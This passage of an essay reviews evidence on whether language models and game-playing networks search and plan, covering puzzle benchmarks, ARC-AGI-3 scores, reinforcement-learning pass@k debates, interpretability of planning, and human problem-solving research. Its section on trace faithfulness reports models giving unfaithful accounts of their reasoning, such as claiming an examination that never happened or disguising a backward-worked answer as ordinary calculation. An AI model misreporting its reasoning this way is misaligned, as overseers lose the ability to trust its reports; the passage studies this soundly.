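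The formula above predicts that a solver following the right algorithm with a small error rate will fail abruptly as puzzles grow, so abrupt failure is weaker evidence of pattern-matching than is often assumed. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) derived the formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, although they started from the hypothesis that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually with size and pattern-matching would fail abruptly.

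The same arithmetic means that a small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the number of steps a solver can complete. At 99% accuracy per step, a solver has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9%, 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this their main argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan in advance so that the models only had to carry it out. They found that a model makes more mistakes once its earlier mistakes are in the text it is reading, and that reasoning reduces this effect.

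A constant error rate doesn't explain everything Apple saw. Claude made its first mistake after more than 100 moves with 10 disks, but before move 50 with 12. If the error rate were constant, adding disks would not make the first mistake come earlier. A constant rate also doesn't explain why the models wrote less working. DeepSeek-R1 still failed at about the same point when Apple made it always choose the most probable token, so bad luck in sampling tokens isn't the cause either.

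*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) located some of the mistakes. It gave models a winning strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting position. The models made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time. The errors inspected were simple copying mistakes. When copying a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

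Taking a majority vote among several answers didn't fix these steps, because the model kept making the same mistake. Asking for eight moves at a time from several nearby positions and combining the answers did help. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour. When it took each step separately, it had failed on puzzles with more than 11. It had the strategy in both cases, so the improvement came from better execution.

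### Following a method and searching for one

The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of search because anyone who knows the method can solve it without searching. On every odd-numbered move, you shift the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle. On every even-numbered move, you make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is, so you never have to compare options. A model that fails at this is bad at following a long procedure, which matters for many practical tasks, but we can't infer from the failure whether it could solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

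Shojaee and colleagues thought that Tower of Hanoi should be harder than a small river crossing puzzle, because there are far more possible sequences of 255 moves than of 11. But Claude made about 100 correct moves in Hanoi and only about four in the river puzzle. The researchers suggested that the training data contained fewer river puzzles. That may be part of the reason, but a solver that knows the Hanoi rule doesn't have to search through the possible sequences, while one without a rule for the river puzzle has to explore.

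Checker Jumping is a better test of search, partly because the algorithm Apple supplied for it happened to be an exhaustive search. The model was supposed to try every legal move and backtrack whenever it got stuck, instead of following a winning strategy like Pushkin and Abbé's. With four checkers of each colour, the row has only 630 possible arrangements. A limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 100 tokens for each, so an orderly search should have fitted, but the models failed at around this size. This is fairly good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a systematic search in writing, even when told how.

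The models may still have searched more loosely, trying some ideas and dropping others. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) explains that such a search can fail when the model picks each step because it looks good on its own. The model can then commit early to a path that leads nowhere, and comparing more candidate steps by the same standard does not help. Planning requires the model to predict later outcomes, use them to judge the present choice, and stay ready to change course. In the number puzzle, always moving closer to the target failed for the same reason.

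### Tests on newer models

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed Apple's results as the product of a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem, but he gave no measurements and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

In published tests on somewhat older models, the failures still occurred, but at larger sizes. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. All six solved the two easiest levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In the water-jug puzzle, where you measure an exact amount by filling, emptying and pouring between two jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth level and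 none solved the fifth.

No model did best on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro got furthest in logic puzzles that ask for values that make a long formula true, while DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level. If each model had one search procedure that worked equally well on every puzzle, we would expect a more consistent ranking. However, the checkers also rejected answers in the wrong format, and the same level may not be equally hard in different puzzles, which weakens this evidence.

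*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into place, simplified so that models would have less to keep track of and the test would measure planning. Performance still declined when the solution took more than 25 moves. Giving the models planning software helped only modestly, whereas Lawsen succeeded in getting models to write programs for Hanoi.

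Results on Blocks World were better. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that the length of Gemini 3.0 Pro's working grew in proportion to the plan's complexity, without the drop that Apple had seen. The model still did well when the researchers disguised the puzzle, so it was not just recognising familiar wording. In its working, it listed the blocks in the way of each one it needed and dealt with them in order. This looks more like applying a method that carries over to new descriptions than like comparing many possible plans.

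### Games without instructions

All of these puzzles come with complete rules. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems handle unfamiliar tasks, released games that leave the rules for the player to discover. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player has to find out what its actions do, how to score the results and what counts as winning before carrying out a strategy. This tests search much better than Hanoi does. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version with six games of eight to ten levels, where each new level introduced new mechanics.

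Blind trial and error lowers the score. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the AI took, and squares the result. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. The early version used the number of actions only to break ties, and a program could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

People can solve every game, but the best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised paper. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. Scores depend on how many actions a model takes as well as which levels it finishes, so they are not the share of games solved. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human baseline, or by being very efficient on some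 levels and failing others.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published by the foundation, also gives a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same day. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The foundation obtained 62.7% with its Standard harness, which favours no company's models and which it treats as the fair basis for comparison. It obtained 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. Comparing 99.9% with the 0.50% from March would count the software's help as progress in the model.

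The gap between the two September scores suggests that much of Astra's remaining difficulty was in keeping track of a long game. That would fit Pushkin and Abbé's finding that their models often identified the right move but miscopied the board.

Astra's score is the strongest evidence from puzzles that a reasoning model can explore an unfamiliar situation and use what it learns. It is less clear how general this skill is. OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, and a model that is good only at exploring small games could get the same score. That possibility would probably not have reassured Yudkowsky much, because his story about dangerous generality began with a system trained on every video game.

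### Right answers from unintended rules

Even a correct answer can give a false impression of what a model has understood. The Santa Fe Institute's *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested this with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver must change a new grid in the same way. The researchers asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule behind it. They then evaluated the models' rules alongside rules from people.

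The models did well on the puzzles, but partly by using "surface-level 'shortcuts'", as Quanta Magazine reports. For example, the intended rule might be to keep the largest shape. The models write each colour as a number, and the largest shape in every example might happen to have the highest-numbered colour. A model that keeps the shape with the highest number, without considering size, will then match all the examples, and will also get the test right if the coincidence holds there.

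The rules the models stated nearly always matched the grids they produced, so the researchers treated those rules as a good guide to how the models had solved the puzzles, though a stated rule may not describe what happened inside the network. If the rules are a good guide, the study is better evidence about how general the models' solutions were than about whether the models searched for them. Finding a shortcut may take some searching, since it has to fit every example. But a shortcut fails on puzzles that lack the coincidence it relies on, whereas the concept of size would carry over to other puzzles.

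*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) found that people working on similar puzzles also sometimes generalise a rule wrongly.

### Whether failure at larger sizes rules out general search

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi in the same summer that a related Gemini model won a gold medal at the IMO. The failure does not prove that such models can't search, for the reasons given in the Hanoi arithmetic. If it did, the medal would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky's view, because a system without general search would have solved hard problems.

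People would fail at these sizes too. Shojaee and colleagues did not compare their models with human solvers, so we don't know at what size people would start to fail. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues remark that a river crossing with 100 pairs would also challenge a human solver. A person who makes an average of one mistake per thousand moves and never checks their work has the same 1.7% chance of a perfect 12-disk answer as a model that does the same. We would attribute the person's failure to tiredness or carelessness rather than an inability to plan.

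A person with a pencil, however, can notice a wrong move and undo it, while the models Apple tested often stuck with an early wrong answer for the rest of their working. This counts against them more than the collapse does, because recovering from a bad path is part of searching. The Checker Jumping result counts against them for the same reason. Neither result rules out some ability to search, but both make it unlikely that the reasoning models of early 2025 had a search procedure that worked reliably across domains. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that this had changed considerably by September 2026, at least in games.

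## Evidence of search in reasoning traces and inside networks

A puzzle score doesn't show how a model found its answers. For more direct evidence, researchers read the model's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, for signs that it proposes options, works out where they lead and drops the bad ones. In some networks, they can also measure and alter internal activity while the network is choosing an answer.

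### Search habits in what models write

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, counted instances of four habits in the traces of small language models: checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. Their main test was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

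All four habits can appear in this puzzle. A solver works backwards by noticing that 32 is 8 × 4, then sets a subgoal of making 8 from the other three numbers. The solver checks a result by working out that (30 − 25) × 4 + 3 is only 23, and backtracks by dropping that attempt and trying another.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of about the same size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before this training, Qwen often checked its work and backtracked, while Llama rarely did.

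To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers showed Llama examples of them before the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it wasn't just copying good solutions. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left it at 30–35%, so extra length alone didn't help. Training Llama on mathematical web pages rewritten as worked reasoning also brought it to Qwen's level, but only if the rewritten pages contained the habits.

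This is good evidence that search-like habits help a model learn from reinforcement, at least in Countdown. But people usually play Countdown by trial and error, so we would expect it to help. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. A different mixture might work better for a difficult proof, and the models in this study were tiny compared with those that win medals.

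Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and instead listed one attempt after another until it reached the target. This makes search harder to measure by reading traces, because a count of checking phrases would have fallen even though the model was still distinguishing failures from successes.

### Searching badly

A model can have these habits and still search poorly. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) call an exploration systematic if it takes only legal steps, reaches a solution, and contains no unnecessary steps. They gave models eight tasks with standard solution methods and had the models write in a fixed notation so that a program could check each step.

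One task was the 24 Game, in which the player makes 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, one model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another model went back and forth between two ideas 90 times and used up its token budget. In other tasks, models skipped branches, returned to the wrong point after a dead end, or carried on from an outdated position.

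Lu and colleagues also explain why such faults may not show up on easy problems. Suppose a problem is a tree of two-way choices, *d* levels deep, with *m* solutions at the ends of its branches. If *q* is the chance that the solver keeps the branch it needs at each choice, its chance of finding a solution is

1 − (1 − *q*ᵈ⁻¹)ᵐ

With *q* = 0.9 and ten solutions, the solver succeeds 99% of the time at a depth of 10, 77% at 20 and only 15% at 40. It searches just as carelessly at every depth, but looks almost perfect on shallow problems. When Lu and colleagues asked six models to list every distinct ordering of a set of items, all six, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew.

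The definition of "systematic" is very strict. Someone playing the 24 Game on paper would probably repeat a few sums and fail to meet the definition too. A model that wanders still proposes options and judges their results, which is enough for consequentialism in the mechanism sense. These results are better evidence against powerful, reliable search in the models of early 2025 than against consequentialism in that sense, and the Checker Jumping experiments also count against such search.

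### Whether training adds solutions or only makes them likelier

If reinforcement learning teaches models to search, they should solve problems they could not solve before. Researchers test this by comparing a reasoning model with its base model, the same model before reinforcement learning. They measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

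Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves one in 5% of attempts and the other in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 60% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate per attempt would rise from 3.5% to 30%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 16 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better at solving problems in one attempt, but the base model can solve more of them if someone sorts through 256 attempts at each.

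Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts at each (small *k*), but that the base models overtook them as *k* grew. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes good reasoning paths more likely without creating new ones.

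A model can reach a correct number through bad reasoning, and repeated attempts give it more chances to guess. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school-level problems, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a program has to pass a set of tests.

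The evidence that the paths already existed in the base model is weaker. It rests partly on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. The base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this comparison covered only two problems. Whether a path counts as already there also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so they used practical numbers such as 128 or 1,024.

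The later paper *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) explains why training loses solutions to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the base model succeeds 1% of the time and training uses eight attempts per problem, about 92% of the groups of eight contain no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's answers less varied, and the rare solution can disappear before training rewards it. In Zhou's experiments, keeping the model close to its base version on the rarely solved problems preserved many of their solutions.

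Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reject the conclusion that training adds nothing new. They found that a fair number of problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) still fell, because the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average success rate on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

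A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a small chance of solving it. If that chance is one in a thousand per attempt, all 256 attempts will fail about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues' other experiment is therefore more convincing. They trained a model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, using a method that makes failed attempts less likely even when there is no success to reward. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Like most experiments in this dispute, this one used a fairly small model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

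The two positions may be closer than they sound. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic as the Tower of Hanoi example, in which small errors at each step ruin a long answer. Suppose a solution has 100 steps and training raises accuracy from 90% to 99% per step. The base model would complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts, and the trained model would complete it in more than one attempt in three. The base model could already do each step, but a few hundred samples from it would be very unlikely to include the whole solution.

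This dispute is mostly about when the search happens. Picking the right answer out of 256 attempts is a search, and training that makes this answer likely on the first attempt amortises that search. But the trained model may still search as it writes. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's rare correct solutions to hard contest problems were often long and included reflection on its own work, so training may have made a way of searching more likely, along with particular answers.

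### How far a trace can be trusted

All the evidence from traces assumes that a trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call such a trace faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes two ways for a trace to be unfaithful. A model may reach an answer first and then write reasons for it, or it may write steps that sound coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

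An early test, from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), is to cut the trace off partway and ask for the answer. If that answer already matches the final one, the remaining text probably didn't help produce it. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley found in 2025 that 30–60% of the steps in the traces of leading open models had very little effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions.

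Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions by asking models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether a river lies south of a certain place and whether that place lies south of the river. Some models consistently answered "no" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash justified its first "no" by comparing the hemispheres of the two places. For the reversed question, it argued that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent.

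GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful in this way on about 13% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched on and a short thinking budget, on 0.04%. Reasoning models had much lower rates than most others, but a low rate shows only that a model's answers are consistent. A model could answer both questions correctly using reasoning that does not appear in its trace.

Arcuschin and colleagues also examined proofs for the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for undergraduates. One problem asks for which whole numbers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning switched off, tried a single example with *n* = 2, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination" had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The final answer was correct, but the trace contains no such examination, so counting phrases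 that sound like search would overstate how much search the trace contains.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, thinks the words in a trace may have little to do with how it helps the model. He told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the trace works like mumbling to jog your memory. In 2025 his laboratory replaced the correct traces in a formal reasoning task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse. A 2024 study at New York University found that rows of dots could sometimes replace a readable trace.

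These results seem to conflict with the Countdown experiment, where meaningless padding didn't help Llama. Perhaps the padding gave Llama no useful habits for reinforcement learning to strengthen, whereas a model trained for a single formal task can learn to use almost any text as working space. If so, the meaning of a trace matters most when a model has to improve through its own attempts, which is how developers train reasoning models.

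There is also a general reason to expect long traces to help models solve hard problems. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it has to spread a long calculation over many tokens, and later tokens can depend on earlier results only through what the model has already processed. The model could still encode those results in a way that readers misunderstand. But if it fails a problem without a trace and solves it with one, the trace is at least part of how it solves the problem.

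Outsiders can't check any of this for the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw traces. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released a summary of the chain of thought. Two experts had rewritten that summary with the help of another model. Such a summary can explain the proof, but it's a poor record of how many ideas the model tried and dropped.

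### Planning inside game-playing networks

Researchers can study the network itself instead of relying on what the model writes. The clearest results come from games, where researchers know what a plan would look like.

The chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a tree search. Erik Jenner and colleagues studied its network alone in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network takes in a position and, in a single pass, assigns a probability to each legal move. To test whether it considers later moves during that pass, the researchers chose puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not.

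Researchers ran the network on a puzzle and again on a slightly altered position where the winning move no longer worked. Then they copied the activity for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how much this changed the network's choice. The effect was small for most squares but often large for the square where the player's following move would land, after the opponent's reply. It's hard to see why that square would matter so much unless the network was taking the later move into account.

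Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that tries to read one fact from a network's internal activity. In positions with a single best line, the probe identified the player's following move 92% of the time. This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, although nobody programmed it to. It is weaker evidence of search, because a network can work out one likely continuation without comparing several.

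A network that plays Sokoban comes closer to full search. It learned by trial and error, without being given a planning program or a model of the game. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would push each box, many moves in advance.

The researchers could also watch these plans develop. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed a route when it was blocked. When the researchers altered the internal plan, the network usually followed the altered version, so the plan was helping to cause its moves. The network also performed better when it had extra computing steps before moving, and it began to benefit from them at about the same time in training as the plans appeared.

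The Sokoban result matters for the claim of 2021–2022 because the developers rewarded success without requiring a search procedure, and a process much like search still developed inside the network. Yudkowsky expected this to happen with hard problems. But people designed Sokoban to require planning, and a network that plans how to push boxes may be unable to plan anything else. The result is therefore evidence that training can produce search, but not that it produces general search.

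### Planning inside a language model

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers built a simplified copy of parts of the network out of "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas such as a word or a place. They traced which features influenced others, then tested their conclusions by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

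In one experiment, a model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the model wrote the first word of the second line, whereas a model that only picks one word after another might not look for a rhyme until the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added the idea of "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed.

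This fits the mechanism sense quite well. The model had more than one possible ending, selected one, and wrote the earlier words to lead to it. This also closely resembles Ngo's 2021 example of writing a poem line by line. Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a reasoning model, so this much planning doesn't depend on reinforcement learning with a long chain of thought.

The study also compared the model's description of its arithmetic with what happened inside it. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to find the last digit exactly. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. In another test, the researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a suggested answer. The model worked backwards from the suggested answer to choose an intermediate number that would lead to it, but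 presented the result as an ordinary calculation.

That last trace is unfaithful, but the case is also an example of search. The model started from a desired result and found a step that would produce it, which was visible only in the network's internals. An unfaithful trace can therefore omit a search that took place, as well as describe one that didn't.

Rhymes and short sums are much simpler than olympiad proofs. Anthropic's method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even those covered only part of the computation. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), which looked inside models that do arithmetic, concluded that reinforcement learning improves their answers by changing the probabilities of the final output, while their internal representations of reasoning errors stay much the same. That fits Yue and colleagues' view,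 but arithmetic errors are a narrow topic, and a model could learn to plan better without representing its mistakes differently. None of these studies observed a model planning a hard proof.

### A chess network without a search program

The most difficult case for the mechanism sense is a system that does well by using the results of searches done by another system. In 2024, Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates.

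The network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. No program searches through the moves that might follow. The network still reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than official ones. In easily won positions, however, many moves have almost the same high estimate, and the network could keep playing such moves without finishing the game.

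At first sight, this is a counterexample to the claim that strong play requires search. The network scores its options but doesn't explicitly predict what each one would lead to. All the predicting happened earlier, when Stockfish searched through possible continuations to produce the training data.

The Leela result makes this less certain. Leela's network also chooses a move in a single pass without a search program, yet it looks ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues' network may do something similar, but they did not investigate this. A network that plays without a search program is therefore not a counterexample unless researchers also show that it doesn't compare future positions internally, which is much harder than showing that a network looks ahead in a few puzzles.

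If they managed it, the network would refute the claim for chess under the mechanism sense, but not under Yudkowsky's argument about the cat, since Stockfish's searches shaped every estimate the network makes. A defender could make the same argument about any trained network, in which case no finding about how a model solves problems could count against the claim.

### A version of the claim that can be tested

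The claim becomes testable again if it is limited to problems for which nobody has already done the search. Ruoss and colleagues could produce 15 billion examples because Stockfish can evaluate a chess position in a fraction of a second, and because new games resemble old ones. Nobody could have built a similar dataset for the Navier–Stokes problem before its solution existed, so amortised search is a poor explanation of the complete proof, though it could well explain most of the steps.

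Improving with more time is one sign that a system is searching. The chess network makes one estimate per move, so it cannot use extra time. The Sokoban network improved with extra computing steps, and reasoning models generally improve with more test-time compute. This is some evidence that these systems do more than look up answers, but it doesn't prove that they search, because long multiplication also takes more time than short multiplication and involves no search.

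A better experiment would interfere with the search itself. Researchers could give a model hard problems whose solutions appeared after its training, prevent it from backtracking or comparing alternatives, and measure how many it still solved with the same number of tokens. A large drop would support the claim. If the model did almost as well, a defender of the claim could still suggest that the comparisons had moved inside the network, as they may have when Qwen stopped writing remarks about its attempts. Researchers would then have to look for comparisons inside the network, using methods that have so far worked on chess moves, boxes and rhymes.

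## How human mathematicians solve problems

Nobody can trace a mathematician's thoughts neuron by neuron, so psychologists usually record people thinking aloud as they solve problems, then study the recordings. Until very recently, only people solved hard new problems, and Yudkowsky relied on their example to argue that people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for handling the world, and that the greatest problem-solvers also think about their own goals and about politics. Knowing how much mathematicians search helps in judging both claims.

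### Means–ends analysis

In *Human Problem Solving* (1972), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described a person solving a problem much as a programmer would describe a search. The person has a starting state, some permitted moves and a test for the goal, and looks for a sequence of moves that passes the test. VanLehn's *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (1988) explains means–ends analysis, a very widely used method. The solver compares the current state with the goal and picks a move that would reduce the difference. If something prevents that move, the solver makes removing the obstacle a smaller goal and applies the same method to it.

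VanLehn's example is Cathy, a nine-year-old who solved a puzzle about three men crossing a river. The men, called Large, Medium and Small, weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and their boat holds 200 pounds. The table traces her solution.

| Who still has to cross | Crossing she chose | What she had to do first |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Medium and Small | Nothing |
| Large | Large | Have Small bring the boat back |
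| Small | Small | Have Medium bring the boat back |
| Medium and Small | Medium and Small | Nothing |

Cathy wanted Large to cross second, then saw that he couldn't "because someone has to sail the boat back". Sending Small back moves him away from the far bank, so a solver who only ever moved men towards that bank would never send him. Always moving closer to the target can fail in the number puzzle too. A solver using means–ends analysis finds the step because getting the boat back has become a goal of its own.

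Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver applied the same method to proofs in logic. In an example from *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, the program has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds that only the left-hand parts differ, sets a subgoal of removing that difference, and applies a rule for swapping the two sides of an "or".

Means–ends analysis is consequentialist in the mechanism sense, since the solver picks moves by predicting what they will change. Anderson (1993) argued that problem solving organises human thought and mainly takes the form of means–ends analysis. But Newell and Simon's theory worked best on puzzles that need no background knowledge, and it assumed that people learn little or nothing while solving them. VanLehn (1988) noted that nobody had built an equally detailed model of an expert at work in a subject like physics.

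### Pólya's advice and Schoenfeld's recordings

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Pólya advised readers facing a hard problem to look for a similar one, break the problem into parts, try special cases or work backwards from the goal. These heuristics often help but do not guarantee a solution.

Mathematicians recognised their own habits in the book, but *Learning to Think Mathematically* (Schoenfeld, 1992) reports that experiments up to the 1970s found little benefit from teaching those habits. In two of these studies, students who learned supposedly general heuristics did not apply them to new kinds of problem. Schoenfeld, a mathematics education researcher at Berkeley, thought the book's advice was too vague for anyone who didn't already know how to follow it.

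For example, one problem asks how the roots of a polynomial change when you reverse the order of its coefficients. The useful special cases here are polynomials that factorise easily. The roots of *x*² − 5*x* + 6 are 2 and 3, and the roots of its reverse, 6*x*² − 5*x* + 1, are 1/2 and 1/3, so you can guess that each root turns into its reciprocal. A student told only to "try special cases" might instead work through polynomials of degree 1, 2 and 3, which can waste a lot of time. Other problems need other special cases, and Schoenfeld thought one could list a dozen or more detailed versions of this strategy, which students can learn.

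A person who is good at trying special cases has learned many narrower skills and when to use each, even though the strategy looks like a single skill that works everywhere. This complicates the idea that mathematicians solve problems by general search.

Schoenfeld also recorded more than a hundred attempts by high school and college students to solve unfamiliar problems. In about 60% of these attempts, the students read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept to it whatever happened. His lecture slides, also titled *Learning to Think Mathematically*, describe two students who had to find the largest triangle that fits inside a circle. They guessed correctly that all its sides are equal, then started calculating its area. After twenty minutes, Schoenfeld asked how knowing the area would help, and they couldn't say.

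By contrast, a mathematician working on a difficult two-part problem spent more than half his time trying to understand it before committing to an approach, and he often commented on his progress. He had many bad ideas but dropped them early. He solved the problem even though he could readily recall fewer of the necessary facts than most of the students who tried it. Schoenfeld called this habit of checking one's own progress "monitoring". In a search, the solver uses it to decide which branches to abandon.

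Students can learn to monitor themselves too. In his course, Schoenfeld asked groups what exactly they were doing, why, and how it would help. By the end of term, they had begun discussing the answers before he asked. After the course, one pair abandoned a first approach within a few minutes and a second after eight and a half minutes of calculation, then quickly found a solution. Schoenfeld attributed success on such problems partly to luck and prior knowledge, but giving up on the bad approaches left the pair time to find a good one.

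These recordings are limited because talking may change how people think, and people can't report steps they aren't aware of. It is also unclear who counts as an expert. DeFranco (1996) describes a pilot study that repeated Schoenfeld's work with eight mathematicians, who were assumed to be experts because they had doctorates, as was common then.

*Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) applies Schoenfeld's categories, such as planning, exploring and verifying, to the traces of DeepSeek-R1, and finds all of them there. This shows that what the model writes is similar to what people say, but the model could have learned the wording from human text without learning the habits. The students are a more useful comparison. Most of them searched badly and stuck to one wrong approach, much as the models did at the 2025 USAMO. We wouldn't conclude from this that the students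 lacked a general ability to search, so the same behaviour in a model is only moderate evidence that the model lacks one.

### Recognition in physics and chess

Experts often need to search much less on familiar problems. Larkin, McDermott and colleagues (1980), in *Models of competence in solving physics problems*, built two computer models that solve physics problems the way more and less competent people do. The models differ in how they select which physical principle to apply and how automatically they apply it. In this line of research, novices tended to work backwards from the quantity they had to find, while experts often worked forwards from the quantities they were given.

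Suppose a car starts from rest and accelerates at 3 metres per second every second for 4 seconds. How far does it go? A novice works backward from the distance, which is the average speed times the time. Finding the average speed requires the final speed, which the novice can calculate as 3 × 4 = 12 metres per second. An expert works forward from the acceleration and time, calculating the final speed of 12 metres per second, then the average of 6, then the distance of 24 metres. Both use the same equations, but only the novice has to keep track of unfinished goals.

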